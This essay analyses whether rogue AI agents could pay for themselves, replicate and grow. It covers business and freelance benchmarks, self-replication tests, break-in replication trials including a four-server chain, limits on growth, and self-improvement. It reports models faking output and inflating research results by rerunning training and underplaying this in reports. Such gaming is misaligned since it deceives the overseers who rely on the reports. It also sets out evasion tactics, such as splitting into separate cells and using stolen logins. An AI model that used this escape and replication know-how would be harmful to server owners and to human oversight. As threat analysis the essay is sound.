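Altogether the businesses made 12 sales in 1,155 hours of trading, or about one every 96 hours. At that rate, an agent paying $1.50 an hour for its machine would need to make about $144 on each sale to cover the rent.

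However, few people would have made a profit from a new business in 77 hours either. The rules also banned unsolicited sales messages, which a rogue AI could send. The test is probably better evidence about *s* than about *w*. A copy that has to build its own business spends money on advertising before it earns anything, so a start-up cost of a month's rent or more seems plausible.

Some agents have been running businesses for longer. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for using the model equal or exceed the café's revenue. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a similar account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

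Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run shop, improved after a poor start. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In the second phase, stronger models with better tools ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic says weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

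This shows that a stronger model with better tools can turn a losing business into a profitable one. But the customers were mainly Anthropic's own staff, so the agent had friendly customers it didn't have to find. According to Slashdot, a related vending machine with less friendly customers went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the AI into giving away its whole stock. A rogue AI would have no owner to replace the stock and would struggle to sue.

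Simulations allow longer tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

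Spread over a year, that comes to about $1.28 an hour, compared with more than $7 for the human strategy. It wouldn't cover the $1.50 rent, and a small model that fits on the rented machine would probably earn less than Opus 5 did. But the comparison is rough, because running one vending machine takes only a small part of an AI's time. If the agent could run ten vending machines at once on the same chip, it would earn several times its rent.

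Cheating doesn't seem to have been necessary for success. In a version where the models competed, Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices and broke 11 truces over pricing, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Breaking rules may therefore add less to a rogue AI's income than one might expect, at least in businesses that honest agents can also run.

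### What agents earn from freelance work

Freelance work would suit a rogue AI better than a café, because it needs no premises or stock. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created a test of how often agents can do such work to a standard a client would accept. Its 240 projects come from the freelance market and include design, software and video, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They took professionals over 6,000 hours and are worth more than $140,000, or about $580 per project.

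When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent matched the human professional on 2.5% of projects. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cited that figure in April 2026 as a reason to doubt that agents could support themselves. By July the figure was out of date, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

The Center also limited each agent's spending on computing, which allows a rough comparison of income and cost. The third column is based on the assumptions that clients pay the full professional price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and that the projects each agent completed were of average value.

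| Model | Projects done acceptably | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about $92 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | about $48 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | about $37 | $50 |

None of the models would have made a profit if it had spent its full limit on every project, though Opus 4.8 would have come close. But the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish below them. If Opus 4.8 spent half its limit on average, it would take in almost twice what it spent.

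These models run on their developers' computers, and a rogue AI that rented its own machine would have different costs. The test allows up to 24 hours per project, which would cost $36 at $1.50 an hour, so an agent that used the full 24 hours each time would break even by completing 6.2% of projects. At 4.2%, the best published result before July, it would earn about $24 per project and run out of money. At Fable 5's 15.8%, it would earn $92 per project and could double every two weeks, again with a start-up cost of one month's rent.

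The range between losing money and growing very fast is therefore narrow, and the best models crossed it in less than a year. This doesn't show that a rogue AI could double every two weeks today, because Fable 5's weights are private and a model that fits on a $1.50 machine would be much weaker.

A rogue AI could do better than these averages by choosing its work. The Center found that agents can finish some coding and digital art jobs within minutes but still fail at others, such as transcribing music. An agent that took only the jobs it was good at might be profitable even if it would fail at most others.

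To do that, it would have to know when its work was good enough, but the Center found that agents are too optimistic about their own output. The Center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 built a 3D model badly and used an image generator to fake a picture of it. A client who discovered this would be unlikely to pay or hire it again.

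The test also doesn't measure whether an AI can find customers, because each project comes with a client's instructions. In Andon Labs' test, where agents had to find their own customers, 10 of the 15 businesses sold nothing. A new freelancer without a name, a portfolio or reviews might do little better.

Prices for this kind of work are also falling. Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the average income per contract was 13% lower, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The same percentage fall would cut the income of the agent in the example from $2.00 to $1.74 an hour and lengthen its doubling time from two months to more than four.

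Total spending on those contracts still rose by about 65%, so the agent would have had more customers to compete for. However, the work that suits a beginner is shrinking, and clients who can get a translation from a chatbot don't need to hire the agent for it. Upwork says AI is hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, and the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026.

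Scattered reports also describe agents that made money outside these tests. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a LinkedIn post about one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, which is too little to rent the machine in the example but enough to rent one at a dollar an hour. At that price, the number of copies would double in a little under four months if every copy could earn as much. They probably couldn't, because a thousand copies would publish two million posts a week for much the same readers.

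Larger sums have come from luck and publicity. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a 2025 BBC headline. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that most such agents depend on meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy largely because they are popular online. An agent might also steal a large sum at once through a flaw in a financial contract, but the victims would try to fix the flaw.

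Unlike a wage, a windfall raises the starting number of copies, *N*₀, but does not by itself change the growth rate, *g*. A million dollars would rent 76 machines for a year at $1.50 an hour each, so it could turn one copy into dozens immediately. But if each copy earned less than its rent, the population would shrink again as the money ran out, unless the agent used that time to find better work.

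A small model that paid market rent and earned money only through honest work would probably lose money in December 2026, or at best grow slowly. Kraprayoon and colleagues similarly suggest that early rogue agents may fail to cover their costs. The evidence is weaker for agents that steal, because none of these tests let an agent defraud real people.

### What it takes to start another copy

An agent with enough money for a second machine still has to obtain one and get itself running there. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well models could do this. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying out a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and staying there for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models.

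The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

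Allowing ten tries makes the scores higher than they would be in practice. An agent loses little by repeating a failed installation, but nine failed identity checks might lead a provider to investigate. Both weaknesses would also raise *s*, since the agent would have to pay for failed attempts and replace copies that stopped working.

Those results are now out of date. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's later figures show success on its self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate without being prompted. The figures therefore measure what models can do if somebody or something leads them to try, not how often that will happen.

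### Copying by breaking in

Palisade was the first to test the whole process by which an agent could hijack a server instead of renting one, from breaking in to running a working copy of itself. In earlier experiments, researchers gave the model access to the target machine, and with that help an older open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts.

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials in which they told an agent to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered test questions. The open-weight models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

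The rates below leave out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Successful copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight, two H100s) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
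| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, one A100) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% across models released nine months apart. The small Qwen model's result is more worrying for growth, because the model did as well as GPT-5.4 but is open-weight and runs on a single A100. But the samples are small, so 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

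Getting a copy to run was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. The models often ran out of working memory or time while moving a file of many gigabytes and starting the copy. Better software around the model tends to fix such problems, and Air and colleagues did not try to optimise that software.

Refusals considerably reduce some of the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of runs overall. But developers of open-weight models can't rely on refusals, because anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and describing the task differently was sometimes enough to prevent a refusal.

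In one trial, Air and colleagues set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

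That trial shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The researchers saved each successful copy and used it to start the next round. Without that help and with only one try at each step, about one chain in a thousand would have reached the third server. A real agent could keep trying, though each failure would give somebody another chance to notice it.

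### Why 54 minutes is not a doubling time

An agent would take much longer to copy itself outside the laboratory, because the researchers removed most of the obstacles it would face there. They planted an easily exploited flaw in each server and left out the defences a company would normally have. They also stored the login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do.

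Air and colleagues also told the agent which server to attack, and every target had suitable chips and enough storage. A real agent would have to search for such machines, and they didn't test searching on a large scale. The program from Toronto, which had to choose its own targets, took about 30 hours to double.

How long an agent takes to find suitable servers can determine whether the number of copies grows at all. Suppose each copy lasts ten days before the server's owner removes it, and a third of its attempts to install a new copy succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B. Each copy has to find three suitable servers in that time to replace itself. If it finds one a day, the population doubles about every three days. If it finds one a week, the population halves about every two weeks, even though installing a copy still takes less than an hour.

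The success rate would also be much lower against servers that nobody had prepared for the test. If it were 3% instead of 33%, each copy would have to find about 33 suitable servers in ten days to replace itself. Better models would raise the rate again, and Claude's improvement shows how quickly that can happen.

Income from hijacked machines can also help pay for rented ones. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so if it earned $1.40 an hour, it could cover the losses of 14 copies on rented machines that each earned $1.40 and paid $1.50 an hour. An agent whose work doesn't quite pay for its machines could therefore keep many rented machines running with a few hijacked ones, as long as it replaced the hijacked ones when their owners took them back.

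## What would limit growth if nobody intervened

An agent that doubled its copies every two months would have nearly 17 million of them after four years. The world had fewer working AI chips than that at the end of 2025, so something would have to slow the growth even if nobody tried to stop it. Whether the agent becomes a nuisance or a disaster depends largely on how early the growth slows.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

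Exponential growth assumes that the ten-thousandth copy finds a machine and a source of income as easily as the first. The simplest way to drop that assumption is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling *K*, the number of copies at which machines, customers or victims run out. When there are *N* copies, the population grows each month at the rate

*g* × (1 − *N* / *K*)

While *N* is much smaller than *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate falls to half its initial value when *N* reaches half the ceiling, and to zero at the ceiling. The table shows the growth of an agent that starts with 100 copies and at first doubles in number every three months.

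| Months | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 388 | 400 | 400 |
| 12 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 24 | 7,200 | 25,000 | 25,600 |
| 36 | 9,800 | 291,000 | 410,000 |

A hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the number of copies after six months by only 3%, and nobody could count hidden copies accurately enough to notice that. Someone who watched the agent double twice would therefore learn how fast it was growing but nothing about where it would stop.

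Extrapolating past growth can lead to large errors, even in a well-documented industry. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, the computing power that chip makers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecast of two more years of sixfold growth would have been nearly six times too high.

Real ceilings also change over time, because the number of chips in the world and the amount of business people do with AI agents keep rising. It is better to estimate *K* by looking at each thing the agent could run out of.

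### What a billion dollars a year would rent

For an agent that rents its machines, money sets a ceiling. If all its copies together can earn at most *Y* a year, and a machine costs *c* a year, then

*K* = *Y* / *c*

Beyond that number, the average copy earns less than its rent.

Suppose that *Y* is $1 billion. At $2 an hour, one GPU costs $17,520 a year, so the agent could rent about 57,000 of them for a year. But $2 is now too low for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the price was $2.74 in actual deals and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices the agent could rent about 42,000 and 32,000 H100s, respectively. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November, so $1 billion would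 rent about 12,000 of them for a year.

METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable rogue agents would acquire more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. By the same formula, renting that many would cost about $240 million a year at October's prices.

Buying chips could eventually give an agent more of them than renting would. The H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That is about 17 months of rent at $2.74 an hour. An agent that spent $1 billion a year on chips at that price could have about 88,000 after three years if it paid nothing for servers, buildings or electricity. In practice, those would cost a great deal, and the agent would need people to install and maintain the equipment.

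Tens of thousands of chips are still very few by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. These figures convert other chips to H100s by their rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* (2026) gives most of its estimates an uncertainty range of roughly a factor of two.

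The stock has grown a lot since then. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year, which would bring the total to the equivalent of around 50 million H100s by now. The 42,000 H100s the agent could rent would be less than 0.1% of that.

The agent's $1 billion is also small compared with chip sales. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $131.4 billion in the nine months to October 2025, according to Epoch AI, or $1 billion about every two days. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Broadcom ships as much computing power in about two days as the agent could rent with its $1 billion.

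### Whether a rogue AI could earn that much

Criminals have stolen this much before. North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in one attack and laundered $160 million within 48 hours. But those hackers have a government behind them, and the agent would have to steal another billion dollars every year to keep 42,000 chips running. The exchanges would also have learned from the last theft.

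A larger population also wouldn't steal proportionally more, because its copies would compete for victims with each other and with human criminals. Given this competition, $1 billion a year is a reasonable figure for a very successful criminal agent, though it isn't a hard limit.

Total demand for lawful work is unlikely to limit a rogue AI's growth. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. A rogue AI with a fiftieth of the May revenue would earn about $900 million a year.

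Falling prices are a bigger obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the cost of getting a given standard of work from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the standard. If prices followed costs down at even the slowest of those rates, work that paid $2.00 an hour would pay about 22 cents an hour after one year. The agent could keep up by switching to newer open-weight models that do more work per hour, but its legal competitors would be using them too.

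Rohlf was more optimistic about the agent's chances. In 2024 he argued that an agent could more than cover its computing costs with surveys, freelance writing and similar jobs. These pay too little for most people to live on, but he reasoned that a machine can work all day for pennies. Lawfully run AI services can also work for pennies, however, so they could compete with the agent for these jobs.

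Rogue copies would also compete with each other for paid work. If customers spend $10 million a year on some kind of work, that money can pay for at most about 400 H100s, however well the copies do the work. To grow further, the agent would have to find new kinds of work, each with its own limit.

A rogue AI would also have to get paid. American banks must verify the identity of a "person" before they open an account, and the law doesn't count an AI agent as a person, so the agent would need an account belonging to a human or a company. It could hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, but many customers want to pay in ordinary money.

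North Korean operatives reportedly got remote IT jobs at more than 320 firms, using AI tools to get hired and to do most of the work, but they still needed people in the United States to make it look as if they were based there. A rogue AI could earn money the same way. It can copy itself in an hour, but finding another reliable accomplice might take weeks. If every few hundred copies needed one, a shortage of accomplices would limit growth long before a shortage of customers did.

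### How many machines it could find

An agent with plenty of money still needs somebody to rent it a machine. One provider that lets AI agents pay in cryptocurrency claims to have hundreds of H100s available. If it had 500, the agent could spend only about $12 million a year there.

Other providers probably rent out machines without asking who the customer is. One participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers mentioned having just rented 24 H100s without an identity check. EconoTimes' October price survey covered 34 providers that advertise H100s, some of which must check their customers. If each had 500 chips available without an identity check, the total would be 17,000. This is a guess, but it suggests that the unchecked market is currently thousands or low tens of thousands of chips.

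That limit would rise sharply if the agent found a company to sign contracts on its behalf. Smuggling shows how much computing power people can obtain covertly when they have willing buyers and middlemen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate is more than ten times what the agent could rent for $1 billion. But businesses paid for the smuggled chips, and a rogue AI would have to raise the money itself.

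The number of machines the agent could steal is harder to estimate because it depends on how many servers with suitable chips are both reachable from the internet and badly protected. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have large security teams, so a rough upper bound is the compute they don't own. According to Epoch AI, they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29%, measured by chips sold by then, was equivalent to about 5.8 million H100s. If the agent controlled one in a thousand of those at any time, it would have the equivalent of about 6,000.

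It could also get into machines at the big five with logins stolen from their customers, who are often less careful than the companies themselves. This could give it a great deal of computing power, but a sudden jump in a customer's bill is hard to miss, and the provider can cancel the login within minutes of noticing.

None of these figures includes gaming computers, since Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. A compressed model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card. A great many of these cards are in private homes, where nobody is watching for intruders. They would be slow and unreliable, and their owners switch them off. Even so, a weak model could grow much further than a strong one, which needs dozens of data-centre chips for each running set of weights.

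### Growing without gaining ground

The number of machines a rogue AI has can rise while its share of the world's compute falls. If the agent grows at a rate *g* and everyone else's compute grows at a rate *G*, then while the agent is small, its share changes at the rate

*g* − *G*

The share rises only if *g* is greater than *G*. Li's 2.6-fold growth in a year means a *G* of about 0.08 a month, or a doubling time of just under nine months. An agent that doubles every ten months therefore loses share, even though its own growth of about 2.3-fold a year would look alarming.

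An agent that doubles its compute every three months would double its share of the total only about every four and a half months, because everyone else's compute is growing too. If it started with 100 of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, it would need 56 months to reach 1% of the total, compared with 37 months if everyone else's compute stood still. It would run out of money before reaching 1%, because that share would by then be equivalent to about 44 million H100s, which would cost more than $1 trillion a year to rent at October's price.

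An agent stuck at a fixed ceiling, such as 42,000 H100s, would lose more than half its share of the industry's computing power every year while the industry kept growing at its present rate.

That rate may not last. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the pace has held since 2024. But Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue. If *G* fell to zero, any rogue AI that was still growing would increase its share of global AI computing capacity.

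Li also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year, much faster than raw computing power, because newer chips suit that work better. A rogue AI that rents new chips gets the same benefit, but one that relies on hijacked older machines would fall behind faster than you would expect from the growth in raw computing power.

### The dispute over whether a rogue AI could compete

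AI safety researchers have argued on the same forum about how much this difference in size matters. The sceptic says that to stay relevant, a rogue AI would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less compute. The sceptic adds that a larger rogue workforce would be easier to detect and shut down, and grants that stopping an AI from committing crimes is hard, but thinks stopping it from paying for compute is relatively easy.

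The researchers on the other side mostly accept that rogue agents couldn't keep up with companies working at full speed. They worry about what would happen if the world decided AI had become too dangerous and the companies slowed down. The authorities can find the employees of a human AI project, but a rogue AI doesn't need employees. One of these researchers thinks that if powerful rogue AIs existed, a serious attempt to slow AI development might be 20% less likely to work.

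The sceptic replies that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue agents. The others doubt it, because large numbers of untracked GPUs are already scattered around the world and a few countries with lax rules would be enough to supply an agent. The agent could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one wouldn't lead to the rest. They compare this to insurgent groups, which have proved very hard to eliminate completely.

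The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The researcher who makes the case about untracked GPUs claims only that roughly human-level rogue AIs would be difficult to shut down completely. The same researcher expects the world could keep rogue AIs from getting even 5% of all GPUs, and thinks the AIs' position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully.

Figures published since then support the sceptic's view on size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, used about 615,000. A rogue AI with $1 billion a year would have less than half of the 103,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

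A slowdown wouldn't easily close that gap. To match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, the agent would have to pay about $42 billion a year in rent. Anthropic now spends roughly that much on compute, based on the figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic can afford this because it has investors and huge revenues, which a rogue AI would not have.

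Size matters less if the agent isn't trying to build the best AI. An agent attacking a hospital needs enough compute to get past the hospital's defences, but it doesn't need more than OpenAI has. The sceptic's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI would overtake everyone, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a smaller one could do.

### Which ceilings depend on somebody acting

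Some of these limits would remain even if everyone ignored the agent, but others exist only because banks and cloud providers turn some customers away.

| What runs out | Rough size today, in H100s | Would it hold if nobody acted against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for rent without identity checks | Thousands to low tens of thousands | No. The limit exists only because other providers check |
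| Machines to hijack | About 6,000, if the agent holds one in a thousand outside the five largest owners | Only while owners keep securing and cleaning them |
| Criminal income of $1 billion a year | About 42,000 | Partly. Victims' defences help, but so do frozen accounts |
| Lawful work | About 400 for every $10 million a year that the agent earns | Yes, because competition keeps prices low |
| The world's AI chips | Around 50 million | Yes |

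Banks check identities mainly to prevent money laundering and fraud, and cloud providers check customers to make sure they will pay. When these checks deny a rogue AI money or computing power, that is interdiction, even if the companies had other reasons for them. Someone who expects a rogue AI to stall at a few thousand machines "by itself" may be relying on interdiction that already exists.

Companies could also weaken these checks unintentionally. Several are building payment systems that let AI agents buy and sell without a human approving each transaction, because their lawful customers want that. Each change that helps lawful agents could also let rogue ones grow further, unless the systems can distinguish between them.

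Without any of these checks, money and competition would be the main limits. An AI that could keep whatever it stole and rent chips from anyone might acquire tens of thousands of them, but one limited to lawful work might never get that many.

### How dangerous a population at its ceiling would be

Even if its growth stopped at a low level, a rogue AI could still run many agents. In a rough calculation on the forum, a very large model with about 10 trillion parameters would need 160 H100 chips, which could together produce up to 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, those chips could run up to 300 agents at once.

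On those assumptions, 500 H100s from a single provider could run about 900 agents, more than the roughly 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. With 42,000 H100s, the number would be close to 80,000, more than a hundred times as many as in that attack.

The comparison exaggerates the danger today, because the Hugging Face agents ran on one of OpenAI's strongest models and a rogue AI would probably have to use a weaker open-weight one. But that difference is shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best private ones at hacking, so models comparable to those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could be available for anyone to download in early 2027.

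## Whether money and compute would make a rogue AI more capable

A rogue AI that had stopped growing at a few thousand machines could still become more dangerous if each copy became more capable. Better copies would earn more, do more harm and be harder to catch. The AI could spend its savings on improving itself instead of renting more machines.

In their IAPS report, Kraprayoon and colleagues divide the ways a rogue AI could use money and compute to become more capable into two kinds. Run-time improvements leave the model's weights alone and change how the agent uses them, for example by giving it better tools or more time to reason. Training-time improvements change the weights themselves. Run-time improvements are much cheaper, but they mostly draw out abilities the model already has, so better tools are unlikely to make a model an expert in a subject it knows nothing about.

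### More copies and longer reasoning

An extra copy costs only the rent on its machine, and what it adds depends on the job. Looking for weaknesses in a thousand organisations is easy to divide among copies. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
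|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the first hundred attempts achieve nearly all of the gain, and the next nine hundred add almost nothing. In the bottom row, no amount of money helps. Real results would probably be worse for the AI than the formula suggests, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and each failure may alert somebody.

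Other jobs, such as winning a particular person's trust, have steps that must happen in order. Suppose a fifth of a job must be done in sequence and the agent can divide the rest among its copies. Ten copies would finish it about 3.6 times as fast as one, but even a million would finish it less than five times as fast.

Longer reasoning also helps, but Kraprayoon and colleagues expect only marginal gains beyond a certain point. It makes every task slower and more expensive, and the owner of a hijacked machine can more easily notice heavy use.

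AI companies can afford far more compute than a rogue AI could. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford remarks that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. The figure is very rough, but it suggests that a company could get much more out of a model than a rogue AI running the same weights.

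### Better software around the model

Improving the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and notes, takes little besides the agent's own working time. Once one copy has written a better version, every other copy can use it without repeating the work.

Better software around a model can produce large gains. Kraprayoon and colleagues cite the security company XBOW, which found that GPT-5 brought a bigger improvement inside XBOW's automated security-testing platform than in its developer's own tests. They also found cases where an older model with good software beat a newer model without it. So tests of a model alone may underestimate what an agent built on it could do after a few months of tinkering.

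These improvements stop when the software has drawn out everything the model can do. An agent that rewrites its own harness while running might break it, or behave so oddly that somebody investigates. A careful rogue AI could test the new version on a spare machine first, as a company can, but it would have to pay for the machine.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game. If this ability carries over to other work, an agent could improve at fraud or programming by doing it. All three models have private weights, though, so for now a rogue AI would probably have to use a model that learns less from practice.

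The agent could also pay for access to a stronger model and give it the hardest parts of a job. That would quickly make the agent more capable, but the provider could see the requests and close the account, leaving the agent as weak as before. Anthropic did this after about ten days in the Chinese espionage case of 2025.

### Further training of the weights it has

A developer can continue training a finished model on examples or practice tasks to make it better at a particular kind of work. A rogue AI with a copy of the weights could do the same.

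One task in OpenRSI, a research project that is building tests for AI research agents, is to improve a model with 122 billion parameters through further training. Each run takes 20,864 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost about $57,000 at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. A hundred copies of a rogue AI that each saved $365 a month could pay for a run in about seven weeks.

A rogue AI could therefore afford a training run long before it was large enough to be a serious threat, but it is much less clear that it would know how to use one to become more capable.

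Epoch AI tested something close to this by giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of further training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, but neither AI had seen it or had internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

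Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which can make luck look like progress. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report.

People at Epoch AI checked the work and found the problem, but a rogue AI would have nobody to do that. It might spend $57,000 on a training run, believe its own report, and replace its working model with one that was no better, or even worse.

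The models had trouble carrying out known ideas as well as thinking of new ones, so a rogue AI might not be able to make up for a lack of new ideas by using published methods. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the original paper.

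This was only one method, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. An agent might also have an easier aim than beating a strong research result, such as removing a model's refusals or making it better at one well-understood task. Either takes much less skill than discovering a general improvement. The usual drawback is that training a model on one thing can make it forget others.

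A rogue AI could also train a small model to imitate its main one, a technique called distillation. The small model might do a narrow job nearly as well on much cheaper hardware, which would lower the AI's costs and could speed up its growth. But a model that learns only from another model rarely becomes more capable than the original.

### Training a new model

Training a leading model from scratch costs far more. Kraprayoon and colleagues put the cost at between $100 million and $1 billion, and cite an Epoch AI estimate that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

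The table compares this with the cheaper kinds of training, at $2.74 an hour. The third column is for the hundred copies that save a combined $36,500 a month. The last column is for a very successful criminal agent that spends $1 billion a year, all of it on training.

| Training | Cost | Time for 100 copies to save up | Time at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch AI's test | $8,200 | 1 week | 4 minutes |
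| OpenRSI's further training of a 122-billion-parameter model | $57,000 | 7 weeks | 30 minutes |
| A new model on the scale of Grok 4 | $674 million | 1,500 years | 8 months |

Even the last figure is too optimistic. During those eight months the agent would have no compute left for earning money. It would also have to pay for the failed experiments that come before a successful run, and collect an enormous amount of training data. It would need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Chips rented in small lots from dozens of providers would sit idle much of the time, waiting for data from one another.

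Training costs for the best models have also risen since Grok 4. One outside guess, based on how much compute Anthropic has, is that training an early version of Claude Mythos took about 10^27 calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the training would have taken about 690 million H100-hours and cost about $1.9 billion.

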